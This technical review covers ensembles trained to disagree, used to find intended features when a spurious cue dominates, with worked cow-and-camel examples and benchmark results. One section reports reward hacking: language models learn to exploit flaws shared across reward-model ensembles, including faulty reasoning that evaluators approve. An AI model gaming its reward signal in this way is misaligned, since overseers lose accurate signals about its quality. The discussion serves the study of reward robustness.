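# Whether ensembles of models trained to differ can find the right feature when the dominant cue is spurious

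## The problem and the proposal to train several models

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into species or tissue samples into tumour and normal. Its developers collect example inputs, each labelled with its correct category, and a training algorithm adjusts a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. The intended feature is the property that the developers want the labels to track, such as the shape of a bird, and that they expect to keep predicting the labels after deployment. Training data often contain other properties that also happen to predict the labels, and those that stop doing so after deployment are called spurious cues.

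*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, already have a thin chest drain to treat it. A model can score well by finding the drain, but it then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

One proposed remedy is to train several models that all fit the labels but differ from one another, in the hope that one relies on the intended feature. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, but *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) connects the problem to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. There too, two things a system might have learned can match on every training example and differ only when circumstances change.

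### A training set that cannot separate two rules

Suppose that every input has two properties, *c* and *s*, each either 0 or 1. The intended feature is *c* and the spurious cue is *s*. Lee and colleagues' example of cow and camel photographs fits this scheme, with *c* as the animal (0 for cow, 1 for camel) and *s* as the background (0 for grass, 1 for sand). In the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so *c* = *s* = label throughout. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about exactly this distribution, with the letters swapped. The two cases in which *c*, *s* and the label all agree have probability 1/2 each, and all other cases have probability 0.

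| *c* | *s* | Share of training examples | Correct label | "Follow *c*" outputs | "Follow *s*" outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cow on sand and the camel on grass are conflict inputs, because the spurious cue and the intended feature indicate different labels. Neither occurs in training, so "follow *c*" and "follow *s*" both score perfectly there. Collecting more photographs from the same source, or setting some aside as a test, does not distinguish the two rules, because they give the same answer on every photograph. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common after deployment, "follow *s*" is right only half the time.

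Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that even an infinite training set cannot supply the missing information. The same photographs and labels could just as well belong to a task about recognising landscapes, so a model cannot learn from them that the developers cared about the animal.

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, has no means of supplying that preference. As Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define it, it looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training data,

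(1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the model's output for input *x*ᵢ is from the label *y*ᵢ. In the running example both rules bring the average error down to zero. Which of them comes out depends on things other than the data, such as the network's architecture and the way the optimiser moves through the space of parameters. In practice networks tend to settle on whichever cue is simplest, a tendency known as simplicity bias. The cue that ordinary training learns first and relies on most is the dominant cue, and the trouble starts when the dominant cue is *s*.

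This situation is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors can behave very differently in deployment. The paper compares the problem to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Lee and colleagues express the same idea as the set of available rules whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most a small number ε. Because ε is small, any two rules in the set give nearly identical answers on that distribution, so no test confined to it can tell them apart.

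D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, and the distinction matters for any remedy that requires models to fit the labels. In their example of structural failure, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and may base that judgement on information missing from the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would then fit the training labels less well than one that used it. In the running example, by contrast, "follow *c*" ties for the best possible score, but training may return something else.

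The problem's difficulty also depends on whether the cue and the feature ever disagree in training. Under complete correlation, they agree on every training example, as in the table. Under incomplete correlation, the training data includes a few labelled conflict inputs. If these make up 5% of the data, "follow *s*" gets 5% of the examples wrong and "follow *c*" gets none wrong, so the labels provide weak evidence for the intended feature. Daniels and colleagues observe that most existing work deals with the incomplete case and gives extra weight to the examples that break the correlation. This approach can't be used under complete correlation, because there are no such examples.

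### Train several models, then choose one

Lee and colleagues propose a two-stage method called DivDis, after the paper's title. The first stage trains a set of members, which are either separate models or output heads on one shared network. Every member has to fit the training labels, and an additional term in the training objective penalises members for being too similar. The second stage picks one member using information that the training set lacked. If one member classifies by animal and another by background, one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to decide between them.

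Teney and colleagues had proposed the same two-stage division a year earlier, with a different way of making the models differ. They acknowledge that their method still needs outside information, but it needs it for selection rather than training. A small labelled sample from the new setting might be enough, or an expert could inspect which part of the image each model uses. Many rival methods need extra information during training, such as a record of the environment each example came from. Pagliardini and colleagues developed D-BAT, a closely related method, at about the same time as DivDis. It trains its models one after another. More recently, Daniels and colleagues developed ACE, which keeps the two stages but trains its models to disagree on only some of the new inputs.

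Let *T* be the set of rules that fit the training data as well as any available rule can, and let *D* be the set of rules that do as well as possible after deployment. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one rule is in both sets. In the running example, "follow *c*" is in both and "follow *s*" is only in *T*. The first stage of these methods returns a handful of rules from *T*, in the hope that at least one is also in *D*.

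This can fail because no rule belongs to both sets, as with the ink marks, where the rule that transfers is not among the best on the training data. It can also fail because such a rule exists but the search misses it, since *T* is very large and the handful is small. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, treat the first stage as the critical one because no selection method can help if none of the trained members is the right rule. Teney and colleagues do not guarantee that the collection will contain a robust predictor. They add that with too few members, one may blend the intended feature with spurious cues, and with too many, several may each capture only a fragment of the intended feature.

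This aim differs from the usual reason for training several models. An ordinary ensemble combines its models' outputs into one prediction, which works because independent errors tend to cancel. If three models are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. Spurious cues break this independence. Members that all follow *s* make the same mistake on every conflict input, so adding more of them doesn't change the vote. If one of three members follows *c* instead, the vote is still wrong on every conflict input, but the hope described above is fulfilled because a good rule is available to choose. Teney and colleagues accordingly say that their work is not about ensembles in the ordinary sense, although the word is still used for the whole family of methods. Both they and Benoit and colleagues often report the accuracy of the best member,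 picked using test labels, which is an upper limit on what someone without those labels could reach.

### The test beds

Most experiments use datasets in which the researchers planted the spurious cue themselves, or at least know what it is.

**MNIST-CIFAR pairs.** In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made each image by stacking two smaller ones, a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and a colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. In all 50,000 training images, one class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck, so the digit and the vehicle are perfectly correlated. The digit is the easy cue. Later work takes the vehicle as the intended feature and tests on images that pair digits and vehicles at random. Networks can learn the vehicle too, as a standard network that Shah and colleagues trained on the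 photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues also use a version that replaces the vehicles with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

Teney and colleagues extended the idea to collages of four images in a two-by-two grid. Each collage contains an MNIST digit, a house-number digit from the SVHN dataset, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10. Each block predicts the label perfectly in the 51,200 training collages. The goal is to train an ensemble whose members between them use all four blocks, since no single block is the intended one. Each of four test sets keeps one block informative while the other three vary at random. To see how hard each block is to learn, the researchers trained their small network on data in which only that block was informative. Its accuracy was 99.7% on MNIST, 89.7% on SVHN, 77.4%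 on Fashion-MNIST and 68.7% on CIFAR-10. Shah and colleagues reached 95.4% on CIFAR-10 with a much larger network and images that were not shrunk, so a low score on the CIFAR block partly reflects the set-up.

To make **Waterbirds**, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The intended feature is the kind of bird (waterbird or landbird), and the easy cue is the background (water or land). In training, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. The group sizes below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

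| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on this dataset, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model is least accurate. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained in the standard way fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but reached only 60.0% on the worst group at test time, against 97.3% on average. The network had evidently fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Its worst-group accuracy also varied with the length of training, and was 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data.

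Some of the labels are also wrong. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labeled "waterbird" are landbirds, so a model that classified them correctly would score lower.

Lee and colleagues made a harder version called Waterbirds-CC, short for "complete correlation". They removed both conflict groups from the training set, which by the counts above leaves 4,555 images. For unlabelled data, they used the original validation images, half of which show a bird on the mismatched background. Training pushes the ensemble members to disagree on these images.

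**CelebA** is a large collection of celebrity photographs annotated for appearance. In the task that Sagawa and colleagues set up, hair colour (blond or dark) is the intended feature and gender is the spurious cue. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The correlation is weaker than in Waterbirds, and it is lopsided, with women making up 94% of the blond group but only about half of the dark-haired one. Gender therefore helps predict hair colour but could not replace the label, since a rule that called every woman blond and every man dark would be right on just 55% of the training images.

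The completely correlated version, CelebA-CC, is a separate set of tasks, and results on it are weak evidence about the hair-colour task. Lee and colleagues built it from four other pairs of attributes, such as a slightly open mouth (intended) and lipstick (spurious), and dropped every training image in which the two labels differ. With such pairs, it is harder to predict which attribute a network will find easier to learn.

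**Camelyon17** consists of microscope images of small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to classify whether a patch contains tumour. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real use, draws on five hospitals and tests models on hospitals absent from the training data. The intended feature is tumour tissue. No spurious cue is annotated, though earlier studies suggest that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Without an annotated cue, nobody can count the conflict inputs, which makes Camelyon17 the test bed furthest from the running example.

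Accuracy still drops clearly at hospitals outside the training set. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network with standard training scored 96.6% on new patches from the three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the other two. Pagliardini and colleagues also used standard training and obtained 80.3% on the official test split. Baselines for the same task can therefore differ by more than ten points, so a method's gain is best judged against a baseline from the same paper.

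## Why independently trained models tend to pick the same cue

The easiest way to get several models is to repeat standard training with different random seeds, which produces an independent ensemble. The seed fixes the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples, so each run ends with different weights. Whether the models rely on different cues depends largely on how hard the cues are to learn relative to each other. Almost every run ends up using the same cue if it is clearly the easiest, but different seeds can lead to different cues when several are about equally easy.

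### What makes a cue simple

Shah and colleagues define simplicity through the decision boundary, the line or surface at which a classifier's answer changes. A feature is simpler if the boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as the feature allows. For example, if a feature is a single number, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, one cut at zero separates them, and the feature is linear. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four cuts. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the linear one is simpler. Nobody can count the pieces for a cue in a photograph, so image experiments usually judge a cue's difficulty by how well a network learns it when trained on that cue alone.

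Shah and colleagues test whether a trained network uses a feature by shuffling that feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link to the label, and checking whether performance drops. One of their datasets has a linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 others at once had no effect. The networks were able to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was absent. On the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, the performance of four standard image networks fell to chance when the digits were randomized and did not change when the vehicles were.

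The bias is strong enough to make networks rely on a less accurate feature. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while 49 seven-slab features always did. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best. The chosen networks still relied on the linear feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy.

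Changing the starting weights or the optimiser did not help either. The result was the same with two common ways of drawing random weights, with initial weights a tenth or ten times the usual size, and with three optimisers. To change the result, the researchers had to start from a network that already used the slabs. They blended its weights with random ones and trained the blend on data that also contained the linear feature. When at least half of the blend was random, the network ended up using only the linear feature. With a smaller random share, it still relied partly on the slabs, but even the unblended network came to use the linear feature as well. Ordinary random starting weights are much further from the slab-using network than those blends were.

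### Most starting points lead to the easy cue

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied why networks prefer some cues when all of them predict the label equally well. They trained three kinds of network, from ten random initialisations each, on images of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the same one of three labels. In the test images the cues conflicted, so each answer showed which cue the network was following. All three kinds relied mainly on colour. Two of them scored no better than chance (one in three) on every other cue. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet-20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order.

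With photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This ranking held across runs, but the margins were smaller. None of the three cues fully explained how well the networks did on the training distribution, so the networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled.

The proposed explanation concerns the space of all possible weight settings, where each point is one network and its height is the training loss. Scimeca and colleagues first trained networks to use one particular cue, by giving them data in which only that cue predicted the label. They then examined the surroundings of each solution in three ways:

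- They plotted the loss along random directions. Colour solutions lay in wide, flat valleys, and orientation solutions in narrow, steep ones.
- They moved each network away from its solution and retrained it on the ambiguous data. Networks that began near a colour solution returned to colour even after a large move. Networks that began near a size, shape or orientation solution drifted towards colour as the move grew.
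- They traced a path of near-zero loss from a colour solution to an orientation solution. The networks along it followed colour until close to the orientation end.

Each new seed picks a random starting point, so if training leads to a model that relies on colour from most of the surrounding space, it will do so for most seeds. The evidence that most of the space leads to colour is indirect, because a few slices and paths cannot measure volume in a space with thousands of dimensions, but all three checks support it.

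Scimeca and colleagues trace this abundance to how much information a network needs to represent each cue. They looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could fit each set of labels with less than 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and 273,000 were not enough for orientation. An earlier theoretical result gives an upper bound on the probability *p*(*f*) that randomly chosen weights will produce a function *f*,

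*p*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* > 0 and *b* are constants. Each extra unit of description length lowers the bound by the same factor, so complex functions quickly become rare. True description length is impossible to compute, and the parameter counts are a rough substitute for it.

When colour was left out of the set of predictive cues, size became the dominant cue, and the order of the rest did not change. In an ensemble whose members are trained to differ, a second member steered away from the dominant cue will therefore probably move to the next easiest one. The ensemble may need many members to reach an intended feature far down the ranking.

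A theoretical study reaches a similar conclusion by following the training process. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analyse networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. Early in training, the neurons barely affect one another. Each one that grows large turns towards a direction *v* that maximises the size of

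*G*(*v*) = (1/2*n*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ φ(*v*, *x*ᵢ),

where φ(*v*, *x*ᵢ) is the neuron's response to input *x*ᵢ and the label *y*ᵢ is 1 or −1. *G* measures how closely the neuron's response tracks the label. It depends on the data and not on the number of neurons, so widening the network adds no new directions to find. A new seed changes which neurons turn in which direction, but the handful of available directions stays the same. For one family of datasets, Tsoy and Konstantinov also show that the bias gets stronger late in training, so training for longer would not bring in the neglected features. The proofs cover only small two-layer networks, although experiments on MNIST-CIFAR pairs gave some support to the idea that features from the middle of training transfer better.

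### One simplest cue, or several equally simple ones

The clearest evidence on ensembles comes from Shah and colleagues, who trained them on two synthetic datasets. In one, every feature was a 5-slab, so all were equally simple, and all predicted the label perfectly. The other had noiseless 7-slab features and one linear feature that noise made uninformative on half of the examples. A classifier that used only the linear feature would be right on the informative half and on half of the rest, or 75% of the time.

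| | All features equally simple | One feature simplest |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy from one feature | 100% for every feature | 75% for the linear feature, 100% for each 7-slab |
| What the members relied on | Different 5-slab features | The linear feature in every case |
| Accuracy of a single network | About 75% | About 75% |
| Effect of combining networks | About 15 points higher with 5 members, 20 with 10 | None with 3, 5 or 10 members |

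Single networks did about equally well on both datasets, but for different reasons. On the first dataset, Shah and colleagues kept the training set small, so each network learned its feature imperfectly and made its own mistakes. Combining the networks averaged out those mistakes. The gains are about what we would expect if the networks' errors were fully independent, in which case a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time with five networks and 95% with ten.

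On the second dataset, every network learned nearly the same boundary and misclassified the same examples. An ensemble of ten therefore did no better than a single network, even though the data contained dozens of features that could have given a perfect score. The two datasets are not perfectly matched, since a 7-slab is harder to learn than a 5-slab and the training sets were small. But in the larger experiment described above, the networks had enough data to learn the 7-slabs and still relied on the linear feature.

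Shah and colleagues suggest that ordinary ensembles may improve accuracy in practice by combining several simple, noisy cues, such as colour and texture, rather than by finding complex ones such as shape. They did not test this conjecture on natural photographs.

Teney and colleagues ran a similar check on their four-block collages. They trained 32 networks that differed only in their seeds, and repeated this five times. For each test set, they reported the best of the 32 networks.

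| Informative block at test time | Network trained on that block alone | Best of 32 networks trained on the full collages |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| SVHN house number | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 77.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 vehicle | 68.7% | 50.1% |

With two classes, guessing gives 50%. Choosing the best of 32 networks on the test set should inflate the score, so scores this close to chance mean that essentially none of the 160 networks had learned anything usable from the other three blocks. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the best scores on those blocks to only 52.9% to 54.9%. Three other standard regularisation methods had no effect. When Teney and colleagues added a penalty for similarity between networks, the same architecture learned from all four blocks, so the earlier failures came from a lack of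 pressure to differ, not a lack of capacity. Independent training also does poorly on photographs, with one such ensemble reaching only 34.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

### When the seed does make a difference

Other experiments seem to contradict this. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in their random seeds, then gave them stress tests, which are test sets that each probe one kind of behaviour ordinary test data doesn't cover. Models that performed about equally well on ordinary data often performed differently on the stress tests.

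Researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary images barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones. The researchers also trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions varied in accuracy within some skin types, but the samples were small and chance could explain much of that variation.

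D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times with different seeds, then trained each copy further on a specific task 20 separate times, which made 100 models. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although all of them did about equally well on the task itself.

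Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give a theory of how different random seeds can produce useful variety among models. They assume that the data is "multi-view", meaning that several features can each identify a class. A car, for instance, might be recognisable by its wheels or its headlights. Suppose most images show both, but a small share μ shows only one. A network that has learned only about wheels fails on the images that show only headlights, which are about μ/2 of the total.

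Once the network classifies most training images correctly, those images no longer change its weights, so it does not learn the other view. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) explains that, in this theory, the remaining examples are too few to teach a new feature, so the network memorises them. A standard network probably did something similar with the 56 waterbirds on land, which it fitted without learning a rule for new ones. A network trained from another seed may learn the headlights first, so an average of several networks covers both views. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for suitable data and a two-layer network, the test error of a single model is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, while that of a large enough ensemble is at most 0.01μ.

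Their experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ten networks trained with different seeds averaged 71.66% accuracy, and combining their outputs gave 76.85%. The ten were almost equally accurate, so the gain came from their getting different images wrong. Training all ten jointly as one large network gave only 68.88%. On synthetic data without several views, ensembles brought no benefit, even though individual networks' accuracy varied more between seeds.

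These results are compatible with the collages because the theory gives the views of a class a roughly equal chance of being learned. The seed then determines which view a network learns, as it did among Shah and colleagues' equally simple slabs. In the collages, the digit was far easier to learn than everything else, so networks learned it whatever the seed. Natural photographs can contain both situations at once. An ensemble of ten networks might gain several points on ordinary test images because some networks learned wheels and others learned headlights. But if every car in the training set also stood on a road, and the road was easier to learn than any part of the car, all ten could still depend on the road. A rise in ordinary test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble avoids relying on a dominant cue.

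The variation in the stress tests is also milder than a change of cue. All 100 BERT models showed a positive correlation with the employment figures, so the seed affected how heavily they relied on gender but did not produce a model that ignored it. The ImageNet models varied by a couple of points, and all of them did badly. This variation is a good reason to test each trained model separately, but it is much less than the two-stage methods require, since they need at least one member that relies on the intended feature.

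### Language models and reward models

Recent experiments with language models show the same division between clear winners and ties. In one informal project, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate Spanish code from English prose. They then tested it on English code and Spanish prose, where the two cues conflict. It sorted these texts mostly by language, not by whether they were code. The researchers repeated the test for 663 pairs drawn from 37 text features, including tone, sentence length and truthfulness. They gave each feature a single strength score, much like a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores to predict which feature the model would follow. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs not used to set the scores. The rankings also carried over fairly well to models of other sizes and from other developers.

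Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn a stronger feature that happened to accompany them in its training examples. The random seed mattered mainly when two features were close in strength. In those cases, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned. But in about 40% of these near-tied runs, the model learned neither feature and gave almost every text the same label. The texts were machine-written and the project was not presented as fully rigorous, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

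Developers already use ensembles of reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. If the reward model has a flaw, the language model tends to learn to exploit it, which is known as reward hacking. An ensemble should help if its members have different flaws, because the other members would not overrate an answer that exploits one member's flaw.

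Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed on answers selected for high scores or written by a model trained to get high scores. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more and overrated more of the same answers.

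Ensembles of five separately pretrained models gave better results than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Gleave and Irving had earlier found little benefit from reward-model ensembles and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the reason. Pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute, however, and the members still learned to reward some of the same flaws. Language models trained against the ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats.

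A little arithmetic shows why adding members does not solve this. Suppose that *M* reward models have errors of equal size and that any two of them have correlation ρ. Averaging them reduces random error only as much as

*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges, where correlated additions bring more votes without a matching amount of information. An error that all members share in full does not shrink at all. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when an ensemble has a systematic bias, training leads to the language model that is best according to the biased average.

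Using several evaluators may not remove the shared weaknesses either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble of models judged a language model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the language model trained on their combined verdict. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the language model had learned patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators approved. Training with a single evaluator led to the same collapse, and the ensemble's main benefit was a smoother reward curve.

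This is a harsher test than the collages, because training searches for answers that every reward model in the ensemble scores too highly. Besides simplicity bias, the labels themselves can cause shared errors. If the people who supplied the preferences tended to favour longer answers, a reward model that favours length fits its labels correctly. That would be a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, and training the members to differ while still fitting the same labels would not remove it.

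## Different predictions and different features are not the same thing

A penalty that pushes members apart during training has to measure how different they are, which it could do in two ways. Members have diversity in predictions, also called diversity in function space, if they give different outputs on some set of inputs. They have diversity in features used if their outputs depend on different properties of the input. The two-stage methods need members that differ in features, but predictions are much easier to compare, because you can run two models on the same photographs and count how often their outputs differ.

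### Four rules that fit the same photographs

In the running example, a rule fits the training photographs if it outputs 0 for a cow on grass and 1 for a camel on sand. Its output for each of the two conflict inputs can be 0 or 1, so exactly four rules fit. Two of them are "follow *c*" and "follow *s*". The other two are "*c* and *s*", which outputs camel only if both the animal and the background indicate camel, and "*c* or *s*", which outputs camel if at least one does. The last two columns below count all four kinds of photograph equally.

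| Rule | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Matches the animal | Matches the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| *s* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| *c* and *s* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| *c* or *s* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |

One ensemble could consist of *c* and *s*, and another of "and" and "or". In both, the members disagree on every conflict input and agree on all others. The two ensembles also have identical averaged outputs, because *c* + *s* always equals ("*c* and *s*") + ("*c* or *s*"). But only the first contains the intended rule, because both members of the second use both properties. For example, moving a camel from sand to grass changes the output of "and", and moving a cow from grass to sand changes the output of "or". A developer choosing from the second ensemble cannot do better than 75%.

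Mutual information is a finer measure than counting disagreements. It gives the amount that one member's output *A* reveals about the other's output *B*:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

For two yes-or-no outputs it ranges from 0 bits, when they are independent, to 1 bit, when either one determines the other. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common, *c* and *s* are independent, which gives 0 bits. The rules "and" and "or" both output 0 on a quarter of the photographs, both output 1 on another quarter, and differ on the remaining half. Overall, "and" outputs 1 a quarter of the time and "or" three quarters of the time, so the sum is

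2 × ¼ log₂(4/3) + ½ log₂(8/9) ≈ 0.12 bits.

On conflict inputs alone, *c* and *s* always give opposite outputs, so each determines the other and their mutual information is 1 bit. On the same inputs, "and" always outputs 0 and "or" always outputs 1. Because both outputs are constant, their mutual information is 0 bits.

| Measure | *c* with *s* | "and" with "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, all four inputs | 50% | 50% |
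| Disagreement, conflict inputs only | 100% | 100% |
| Mutual information, all four inputs | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Mutual information, conflict inputs only | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A search for low mutual information would therefore favour the ensemble with the intended rule if the search used all four kinds of photograph. If it used only conflict inputs, it would favour the ensemble without that rule.

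### Other ways the two kinds of diversity come apart

Lee and colleagues pair a model with an "adversary" that gives the exact opposite output on every new input. The two disagree completely but rely on the same features. The adversary could still fit the training labels if something in the images, such as a different camera, allowed it to recognise the new ones. This pair gets the highest possible disagreement rate, but mutual information correctly shows that their outputs are closely related, so Lee and colleagues train with mutual information. On conflict inputs alone, however, *c* and *s* are also exact opposites, so output statistics on those inputs cannot distinguish two models that use different features from two that use the same feature in opposite directions.

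Models can also agree while using different features, as *c* and *s* do on every training photograph. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained three models to use different features when answering questions about pictures. The models gave the same answers to most training and validation questions. When asked whether the man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses, all three wrongly answered yes, although maps of the image regions behind each answer showed different objects.

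Comparing the models' weights does not show whether they use different features either, because very different weights can compute the same function. The simplest example is reordering the neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out how much freedom there is to change the weights of a two-layer linear network, which computes **W**₂**W**₁**x** from an input **x**, without changing its function. For any invertible matrix **Q**, replacing **W**₁ with **QW**₁ and **W**₂ with **W**₂**Q**⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but not the output, because the two changes cancel. In one demonstration, the network placed items in a hierarchy correctly while its hidden activity for those items, when plotted, formed the outline of an elephant. Conversely, networks with the same hidden activity can compute different functions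 if their output layers differ. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its inputs did not remove the freedom to change hidden activity without changing the function, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its weights removed much of it.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that similar internal representations guarantee similar function. This seems to contradict part of what Braun and colleagues report, but the two papers define function differently. Braun and colleagues mean the network's actual output, whereas Almudévar and Ortega mean the best prediction that some output layer could extract from the representation. Almudévar and Ortega also find that two representations can look different if the comparison allows only rotations, but equivalent if it allows more complicated transformations.

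In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) ran into these problems when trying to make networks learn different features. After training one network, Yunis took the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, barred the next network from using them, and repeated this many times. This worked for a small network on the MNIST-CIFAR pairs. The first networks relied only on the digit, like those in earlier experiments. Later networks misclassified more than 60% of images when the vehicle was swapped for one from the other class, so they had come to rely on the vehicle.

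On a larger image classifier, the barred directions made little difference. Yunis used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare hidden layers. CKA measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar, ignoring the order of the neurons. By this measure, the networks resembled one another about as much as networks from an independent ensemble. Yunis concludes that the networks had probably relearned the same features in a different arrangement.

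In the next attempt, Yunis penalised CKA similarity directly while training image classifiers on ImageNet, then tested how well a simple classifier could sort CIFAR-100 images using the ensemble's combined representations. Accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 29.8% for an independent ensemble. But the penalty brought no gain with small language models. It made their hidden representations less similar, while their outputs stayed much the same. Several penalties on the outputs themselves also failed to beat independent ensembles on text from a new source.

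### Measuring differences in predictions

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two models predict different classes. It depends on accuracy, since two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of inputs, while two that are each 60% accurate can disagree on up to 80%. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore divide the rate by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the accuracy of the model they are comparing with a reference model.

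Another measure, error consistency, asks whether two models are right and wrong on the same inputs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes how it starts from the observed share *c*_obs of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. It then corrects for the share *c*_exp that we would expect from their accuracies alone:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

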